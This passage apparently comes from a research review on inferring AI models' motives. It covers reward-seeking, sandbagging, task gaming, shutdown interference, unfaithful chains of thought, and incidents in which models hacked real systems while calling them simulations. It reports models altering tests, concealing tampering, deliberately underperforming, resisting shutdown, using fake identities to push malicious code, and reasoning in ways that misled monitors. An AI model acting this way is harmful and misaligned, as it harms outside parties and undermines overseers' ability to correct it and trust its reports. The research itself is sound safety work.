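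An experiment like this creates conditions in which two goals predict different behaviour. Moving the coin did this for the CoinRun agent. With a language model, the experimenter often has to change a belief instead of an object, which is harder to do without changing other things too.

Deliberately changing a factor also gives better evidence than waiting for it to vary. Suppose a model cuts corners less often when a human reviewer will check its work. The reviewer may be deterring it, or people may ask for reviewers mainly on easy tasks, which offer fewer chances to cut corners. If the experimenter assigns reviewers to tasks at random, only the first explanation still predicts less corner-cutting on reviewed tasks.

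### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied this logic to OpenAI's models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A high score alone doesn't show reward-seeking, because a model can score well without having any concept of reward.

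The simplest method would be to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a model might not believe them, because the preferences in these experiments were invented and often silly (one had OpenAI's leadership insisting on a particular way of writing loops). The model might also recognise that it is being tested and do what it thinks the testers want.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the model. They generated thousands of news articles, memos, textbooks and academic papers written as if a certain claim were true, then continued the model's training on them, a step called finetuning. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behaved, because a model might simply imitate behaviour it had read about. Most of the preferences concerned neutral matters of coding style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a loop or with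 a more compact expression called a list comprehension.

A single belief of this kind would not be enough to separate the motives. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing them. It may want the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and want to please them. Højmark and colleagues call this second possibility belief transfer, and it spoiled their early experiments. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Reading many documents about comprehensions might also make any model more likely to use them.

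One experiment tried to separate such motives by giving the grader and the users opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse.

| What drives the model's choice | Learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions | Learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops | Learns the reverse |
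|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Loops |
| The users' wishes | Comprehensions, if it assumes users agree with the grader | Loops | Comprehensions |
| Familiarity with whatever the documents discuss | Comprehensions | No change in either direction | No change in either direction |

The measure, which Højmark and colleagues call the grader gap, compares the two copies:

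grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is one option (comprehensions), ¬f is the alternative (loops), G is the grader and D is the opposing party. The first term is how often the model produces f after learning that the grader prefers f and D prefers ¬f. The second is how often it produces f after learning the reverse. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference over D's. If the model already tended to use comprehensions, that tendency raises both rates and largely cancels out.

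A rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit, so for most comparisons the researchers replace each rate r with its log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)). Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues measured four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each checkpoint required 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions.

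The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose from the early to the late checkpoints no matter which party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests, possibly because the models recalled the documents less often on those tests.

Only the gaps involving the grader grew, but this doesn't rule out the explanation that later checkpoints simply learned more from the documents. If a model had always preferred the grader and didn't care about the differences between the other parties, getting better at learning from documents would produce the same pattern. Its grader gap would grow and the other gaps would stay near zero. The researchers examined this explanation and several others separately and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

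The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

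| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second at the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high at the late one. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

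The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents, so that figure does not show that they made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it usually keep its promise, even though the documents that said so also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point, perhaps because any discussion of honesty made the model more honest.

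### Checking the measure on known motives

Nobody knows o3's true goals, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose dispositions they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every gap favoured the party that the version was trained to please. When the grader's preferences opposed those of users, for example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

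The version trained to please users did less well, leaning slightly towards the grader on the three other tests. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new disposition least thoroughly. Its gaps had still moved towards users compared with the original model's. This suggests that a grader gap is more reliable for comparing two models than for judging one on its own.

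Redwood Research provided a more independent check with two models it had trained on coding problems, both of which had learned to cheat by altering the tests. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in its version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Redwood's impression was that the gpt-oss-120b version had learned to seek reward faster and more thoroughly. None of the documents mentioned the models' cheats, so the larger gaps suggest a general tendency to satisfy graders.

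### Wanting reward for itself

A model may seek a grader's approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or as a way to avoid retraining or gain influence later (instrumental reward-seeking). Højmark and colleagues' definition does not distinguish between the two. Their experiment doesn't either, because both kinds of model would follow the grader's supposed preferences. The two should behave differently once the grader's approval no longer affects anything else the model cares about. An instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to please the grader, but a terminal one might still try.

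One researcher who had studied o3's reasoning at the end of this training run thought the correct interpretation of its motives was "we can't tell what it is". The researcher said people commonly concluded instead that the model only wanted reward on its current task and was therefore less worrying. The usual way to find out would be to give the model a reason to reveal its motives, as in Redwood Research's proposal to offer a model control of its own training. But o3 responded to nearly any such test with long reasoning about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and that reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

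Another researcher thought that the clumsiness of some of o3's behaviour was a clue to its motives. In a test much like the one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6, the late checkpoint answered a request for a random odd number with 4. The second researcher argued that a model protecting a hidden goal would surely not give itself away for so little. The first researcher replied that it might, if it correctly expected that developers would not respond to a trivial cheat with retraining that could remove its goal. The answer 4 is therefore evidence of terminal reward-seeking only if the model expected such retraining, so an experimenter would have to vary that expectation too.

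### Investigating a suspicious act

Investigators often have to infer a motive from an alarming act. Suppose a company catches its coding agent putting a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may be trying to escape oversight, or it may have made a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that seemingly concerning behaviour is often compatible with a benign explanation. Researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics, or model incrimination when the aim is to establish whether a model acted with bad intent.

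*Model Incrimination* (2026) sets out a simple protocol and applies it in six environments where models behave in concerning ways. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about its motive, then test them by changing the prompt or the environment. Since nobody knows the true motive, they judge the hypotheses by whether independent experiments agree.

One investigation studied Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model had to set up a check that blocks any change to a codebase containing a certain kind of error, and then submit a small change of its own. The codebase was already full of these errors, and in 13% of runs the model found a way around the check instead of fixing them all. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the case as an outsider, it never recommended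 leaving the errors, which it would be expected to do sometimes if it thought they should stay. The researchers concluded that the model was disposed to take the easier course.

*Model Incrimination* could not settle whether a model that took shortcuts knew that the user would object. The researchers let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. They expected a model that knew the user would object to choose the narrower review more often after taking a shortcut. It did not, but it might have misunderstood the choice, suspected a test, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide one. The paper also reports that reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

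*Why did my model do that?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) describes four other investigations. In the first, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a passage saying that its main client was using the company's product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed concerns about this in 65% of runs, and in none when the investigators replaced the passage with harmless text.

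Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Combining several changes lowered it to about 3%. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no significant difference on its own. But after the investigators had removed several other reasons for disclosure, including a hint that the company was misrepresenting its business, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. A reason can therefore affect behaviour even if removing it alone changes nothing, as with the donor in Ward and colleagues' example.

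How often the model disclosed its concerns also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors, 29% to a reporter and 11% to landlords. Singh and colleagues conclude that ethical concern was the largest single motive, but that the model mainly wanted to warn people who had money at stake. These two motives are hard to separate because the investigators removed the ethical content by replacing the surveillance of people with the surveillance of vehicles, which also removed a scandal that could have cost investors money. Some of the fall to 35% may therefore reflect concern for investors.

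In the second investigation, DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a note from an earlier instance of itself. The note said the earlier instance had made the questions too easy so that nobody could use the results to assess models for autonomous weapons. R1 then filled in a form with a question about whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, R1 concealed the tampering in 7.4% of runs. Changing the note's author in this way at most halved the rate in other models.

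R1 expressed doubt about its own notes and a stranger's at similar rates (12.2% and 16.6%), which suggests that it did not simply trust its own more. Singh and colleagues infer that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self, but acknowledge that they have not established what this means. R1 may have adopted the earlier instance's values or responded to any mention of it. The rate also fell substantially when they deleted the sentence "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note.

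The third investigation gave Kimi K2 Thinking 15 guesses to find a secret number, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The model could cheat by reading the file that contained the number, and it did so in 76.8% of runs. With reliable hints, it cheated in only 8.1%, so most of the cheating depended on the difficulty of the task. It was less clear whether the model thought it was allowed to read the file. When asked afterwards about its own solution, the model called it legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when asked about the same solution in the third person. That looks like rationalisation, though an answer given afterwards is weak evidence of what the model thought when it acted.

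*Why do models task game?* (2026) examines task gaming, which means appearing to complete a task without really doing so, across many tasks instead of in a single incident. DeepSeek v4 Pro's task gaming depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. A crude habit would not vary in this way. In one run, the model had to make a program draw charts faster without changing how they looked. After noticing that the automatic checks would not compare the charts, it submitted a version that was fast but drew them differently. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs, and the paper's finding is that beliefs about oversight can cause task gaming, not that they usually do.

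### Failing a test on purpose

Singh and colleagues' fourth investigation led to a dispute. In it, a model takes an arithmetic test, and the documentation says that if the model scores above 50%, the developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Summerfield and colleagues discussed a version that gave the model a goal. This one did not, but R1 still deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%.

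R1's reasoning repeatedly showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail. Singh and colleagues tried two sets of changes intended to remove only that confusion. In one, they deleted a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, lengthened the documentation and marked the warning as a note for developers. In the other, they moved the warning to a log of past changes, with an explanation that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. Underperformance fell to 4.2% in R1 and disappeared in o3. They concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the underperformance.

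A researcher who had worked on more extensive tests of o3 disagreed. In those tests, o3 underperformed when a high score would prevent its deployment or cause it to lose some of its knowledge, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. The investigators answered that only a threat to deployment conflicted with the prompt's sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, so only that threat would confuse o3. The researcher then produced results from prompts without that sentence. In many of them, o3 still underperformed, and again only when its deployment or knowledge was at stake. The investigators accepted that this answered their objection and said they regretted wording their conclusion so strongly, but they remained confident about R1.

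The two sides still disagreed about what it means when a change to the prompt makes misconduct disappear. The researcher expected that such a change would nearly always exist, even for a model that really was sabotaging its tests, and that people would then attribute the sabotage to confusion. The investigators replied that they had not searched for a change that worked, because they had designed their changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without adjustment. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the changes affected only the model's confusion. A model that wanted to be deployed might have suspected a trap when it found a warning it was not supposed to see.

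### Interfering with a shutdown

A similar dispute began in 2025, when Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models maths problems and told them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed to allow it. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined the same setting and found that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model had to finish the problems but also allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When they made it clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the interference stopped. Palisade responded by testing more models and different wordings. Some models still interfered when explicitly instructed not to, although clearer and more emphatic instructions affected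 how often they did.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is good evidence that the model they tested did not value its own survival above everything else, since such a model would have no reason to comply just because an instruction had become clearer. Palisade's later results suggest that ambiguity does not explain every case. Both sets of results fit a third motive, a strong tendency to finish the task, which a clear instruction usually, but not always, overcomes. Palisade's later paper also attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. *Why do models task game?* found a comparable tendency in other models, which disobeyed instructions to undo their work and kept improving code after being told that no more work was needed.

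Researchers could test this by scheduling the shutdown for after the last problem. A model that only wanted to finish should then allow it, but one that wanted to keep running should still resist. Wanting only to finish can still be a problem, because operators may need to stop the model halfway. A model that interferes with a shutdown to finish its task is protecting itself as a means to an end, like the robot that resists being switched off before it has fetched the coffee.

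### From a change in behaviour to a motive

An experimenter can set a belief one way in half of the runs and the other way in the rest. If the behaviour differs, something about the change caused the difference, which tells us about the facts the behaviour depends on. To infer the model's motive, we also have to assume that the change altered the intended belief and nothing else that matters.

An edit can fail this condition by changing too much, as when replacing people with vehicles also removed a risk to investors. It can also change too little if the model infers the deleted fact from the rest of the prompt. Investigators can partly check for both problems by examining how the model interprets the edited version. Singh and colleagues say they rarely got an edit right the first time. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, which draws on work with more than 20 environments,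 recommends building better tests from the start by ruling out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion before asking about motives.

A further difficulty is that finetuning produces a new model, while the conclusion is about the original. Højmark and colleagues assume that their documents changed only the intended beliefs. They support this with tests on models with known dispositions, but they did not compare the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts. Differences between the sets of documents could also bias the results. For example, if the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about users, every model would seem to favour the grader. This could distort the gap for a single model, but it would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints finetuned on the same documents.

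Even a perfectly clean experiment relies on an assumption about the model's rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent would have the same grader gap as a model that wanted approval, though few people would take that possibility seriously. More realistically, a model might want to please users but have learned to treat the grader's preferences as the best guide to what users want, even when documents indicate otherwise. It would also side with the grader, but only because it was mistaken about what users want.

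Running many such experiments is becoming easier. Anthropic has built an automated system in which one AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each unexpected behaviour. The agent edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs, and a separate judge scores how well the results support the explanation. More experiments can expose a bad edit, especially if they don't all share the same flaw.

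A lack of change is harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training methods extensively before they got reliable results, so if both copies of an unfamiliar model behave the same way, it might mean only that the documents did not work. They are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might realise that someone had implanted a belief and hide their preferences. Both copies would then behave the same way, just as they would if the model did not care about the grader.

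## Whether a model's written reasoning gives its reason for acting

Most of the investigations in the last section began with the model's chain of thought, the obvious place to look for a reason. The chain of thought is usually in plain English, and it often has the form Anscombe expected a reason to take. When a model notes that the automatic checks won't compare its charts and then submits charts that look wrong, we seem to know why it submitted them.

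A technical argument also supports trusting this text. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes the next one. To solve a long problem, it has to spread the work over many tokens and read back what it has written. The written steps of a long calculation are therefore among the causes of the answer. Investigators depend on written reasoning in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) ranks written reasoning and answers to questions above experiments and internal evidence, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) say they could not have understood the incident they studied without the chain of thought.

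However, the technical argument is narrower than it seems. A model may need to write down the intermediate results of a hard calculation, but it doesn't need to write down why it is doing it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports the considerations that led to the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted option, it had presumably used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models had not left out the hint to save space.

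Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These are hard tests of faithfulness, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out in writing. The models tested are also old, but the problem has persisted in newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave the even number that its instructions seemed to reward, without ever mentioning the reward. Anthropic cites its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, as further evidence that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

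People also leave out causes when they explain their own behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In other studies, people who only heard about a situation explained the participants' behaviour in much the same way as the participants did. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out their reasons from common ideas about what influences behaviour, instead of observing the causes in their own minds.

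A model trained on human writing has presumably learned the same common ideas about why people act, so it can give a plausible reason even when that reason is wrong. The shoppers explained their choices afterwards, whereas a model writes its reasoning first, but a shopper thinking aloud while choosing would probably not have mentioned the position either. Because a stated reason can be sincere and still wrong, as the shoppers' reasons were, it is harder to tell whether a model that gives a false reason for doing harm is lying.

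### A simulation that was real

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because someone had configured the test environment wrongly.

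In their chains of thought, the models often called the real internet a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. News reports repeated this explanation, including Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), which said Mythos 5 had acted "believing it was part of a simulation". In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only evidence was what Claude had said.

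The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5. Over nearly 1,900 actions, it published malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 outside machines installed it, and then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that all this was simulated.

There are at least four ways to read such statements. Mythos 5 may have sincerely but wrongly believed that the internet was simulated, and would have stopped if it had known the truth. It may have been biased towards finishing its task, and concluded that the internet was simulated because this allowed it to continue. It may have stated a belief that it did not hold. Or it may have had no belief either way, and called things simulated only because that suited a text about a hacking exercise.

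### What changed Anthropic's mind

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that the systems were real. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the command outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It attributed 72% of the outputs to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

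This makes it less likely that the original sincerely erred because it couldn't understand the evidence. But the comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked only the copies whether the outputs were real. The original had also read that it had no internet access, which gave it good reason to expect a simulation and to interpret realistic outputs differently from the copies.

Still, evidence should eventually overcome such an expectation. Suppose the model first put the odds that its surroundings were simulated at 1,000 to 1, and each output was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. Ten independent outputs would bring the odds to about even, and 20 would make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 saw many more than 20. To keep its view, it had to suppose that the simulation was good enough to produce the same outputs,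 and it did. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

The researchers then stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This had fallen to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the software. If the model had made a sincere error, it should have become less confident that it was in a simulation as contrary evidence built up, so this result is also better explained by bias.

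When a transcript grows too long, the system replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. The figure had been declining, but it jumped to about 40% after the second compaction, then settled around 30%. Mythos 5's confidence therefore seems to have depended partly on whether it could see its own earlier text.

Some of the model's answers suggest that it did not hold the belief it stated. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it backed away from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced what it was doing in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a "lazy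 hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

Anthropic points out that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what the model believes. This is true if the model has one stable belief, but Mythos 5's answers also changed with the wording of the question, as we would expect if it had no settled belief. Most of its private answers still denied any harm, which is odd if it was hiding what it thought from its operators.

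### Changing the evidence

The researchers next edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that it was on the real internet, such as a genuine security certificate. They let the model continue from there. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs.

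If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have led to fewer attacks. It did not, which is the strongest evidence against a sincere error. This result also counts against the version of the bias explanation in which the bias produces a false belief that makes the attack seem acceptable. The belief may have been a justification that Mythos 5 could give but did not need in order to attack.

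The result was different when the researchers added a blunter line, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Whether the target was real therefore made some difference to what it did, which would be hard to explain if its remarks about simulations had nothing to do with its reasons for acting. Perhaps it was willing to continue as long as there was any doubt, since a target that "might be real" might also be simulated.

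Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It suggests that the model continued partly because it had already been continuing, which is not quite the same as wanting to finish.

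Anthropic also examined the model's activations. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, described something as real at some point in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model wrote that the environment was simulated. Another tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found slightly more signs of words like "probably" in sentences about the simulation than in comparable text (11.6% of positions against 8.2%).

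Anthropic rightly treats these results as inconclusive evidence that Mythos 5 did not fully believe what it wrote. The autoencoders can invent details, and some of their output may only restate the text. For instance, in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied causing harm, their output described the model as rationalising or building a justification. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so this description might have been accurate even if the argument was sincere.

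### When the stated reason holds up

Two other models in Anthropic's investigation make a useful contrast, because what they wrote was a better guide to what they would do.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. It described the company's website as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers asked, it called the company real in 89% of answers and said it had authorisation in 75%. If it attacked because it believed it had authorisation, evidence that it lacked permission should have stopped it, but more evidence that the company was real should not have.

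| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The results fit the written reasoning well, so Opus 4.7 is the model most likely to have made a sincere error, though about whether it had permission rather than whether the situation was real. The error was careless, since whenever the researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, the model conceded that its actions were not permitted.

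The other model was an unnamed Anthropic research model. After its target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model was biased towards this conclusion, since it interpreted only 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign of the real internet, compared with 66% for a separate copy of the model. But it later recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking that company.

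The model may have stopped there by chance, since it stopped in only 5.5% of runs when the researchers reran the transcript from that point. It never stopped when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. Its stated belief therefore seems to have guided its actions, which is evidence that it wasn't only pretending or acting without a belief. Alternatively, it might have followed any statement placed in its reasoning, whether or not doing so amounted to a belief.

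When the researchers told this model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. An early version of Opus 4.6, involved in a fourth incident, tried eight times to abandon its task, but another configuration mistake prevented it. A model that seems determined to get the flag may therefore be continuing partly because it has no way to stop.

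### Sixteen corrections

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran tests in which it deliberately allowed models internet access. It found that the models took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

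Mythos 5's statements gave conflicting evidence about whether it recognised that its targets were real people. It called them "personas", but Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes it as concluding that it was on the real GitHub, a code-sharing site, "so the consequences are genuine". The institute's August report, which Willison quotes, left it uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

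Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute then tested whether clearer information would have stopped Mythos 5. They took the summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and replaced words such as "persona" with more neutral ones. They then added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs, they let the model continue its task while another program simulated the results of its commands, so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

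After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 25 samples at each of nine edit levels, the highest being 16. They counted both preparing and attempting an attack as continuing it.

They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but it is clearly lower than before. Mythos 5 seems to have responded much more to a prohibition than to the facts that made it necessary. Opus 4.7 responded similarly when it was denied permission.

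Järviniemi and colleagues' result looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one line about the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its software. The two attacks were different, and the position of the information may also have mattered. Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received, while the institute put its corrections in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's reminders about scope also worked best when they came last.

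The institute's result is strong evidence against a sincere error, since Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion from its notes and attacked anyway. It is weaker evidence that the model was pretending, because a question about harm makes the model consider harm, and the task doesn't. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, the chain of thought mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked. In the other runs, the model may have hidden what it knew or not used it.

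Other models had the same inconsistency. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Researchers comparing what a model says with what it does therefore need to ask more than one question.

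### The case for motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, what people want to be true affects how they judge the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 did something similar. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and counted how often each appeared. One of the most common was that an AI must be maintaining the project because it contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on one, which assumes that the exercise required the attack. Mythos 5 sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it was released that year.

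They argue that a lack of ability doesn't explain these bad arguments, because Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models from the same company. Also, every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

The second part is less convincing than the first. The maintainer was a person, so a model that concluded this had good evidence and little need for bad arguments. A better test would use a target that really was simulated, in a task that the model could finish only by treating the target as real. If the model then used bad arguments to conclude that the target was real, the task would be the likely cause.

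Even if the reasoning was biased, we still need to know what it was biased towards. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but say this "is difficult to analyse". They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish, and acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic, which could examine the training, found biased reasoning during it but saw no increase over time and could not identify a single cause. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of mentalistic wording also applies here, since calling the reasoning "motivated" suggests a motive that nobody has yet identified.

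Biased reasoning can mislead anyone who relies on the chain of thought, whatever caused the bias. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have caught the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model, but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

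### Good conduct under suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks were. Each model had a hacking exercise to solve and a record of failed attempts, and could try to reach its target by attacking an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, as a share of runs, and the main kind of reason in its chain of thought when it did not go through with such an attack.

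| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
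| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but possibly for different reasons. If their stated reasons are correct, GPT-5.5 might attack once it became better at hacking, while Opus 5.5 would still decline. Their behaviour is identical, so we have to trust the chain of thought to tell them apart.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did. They also raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested much more often in their chain of thought, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from the models suspecting a test.

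By a rough calculation, awareness could explain the whole improvement only if a newer model suspected a test in nearly every run. Suppose the model attacked at Mythos 5's rate of 60% when it did not suspect a test, and never attacked when it did. For its overall rate to be 1%, it would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs. If it suspected one in only half of them, its rate would be 30%. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test is not enough to check this explanation, because a model can suspect a test without writing so, just as it can use a hint without mentioning it.

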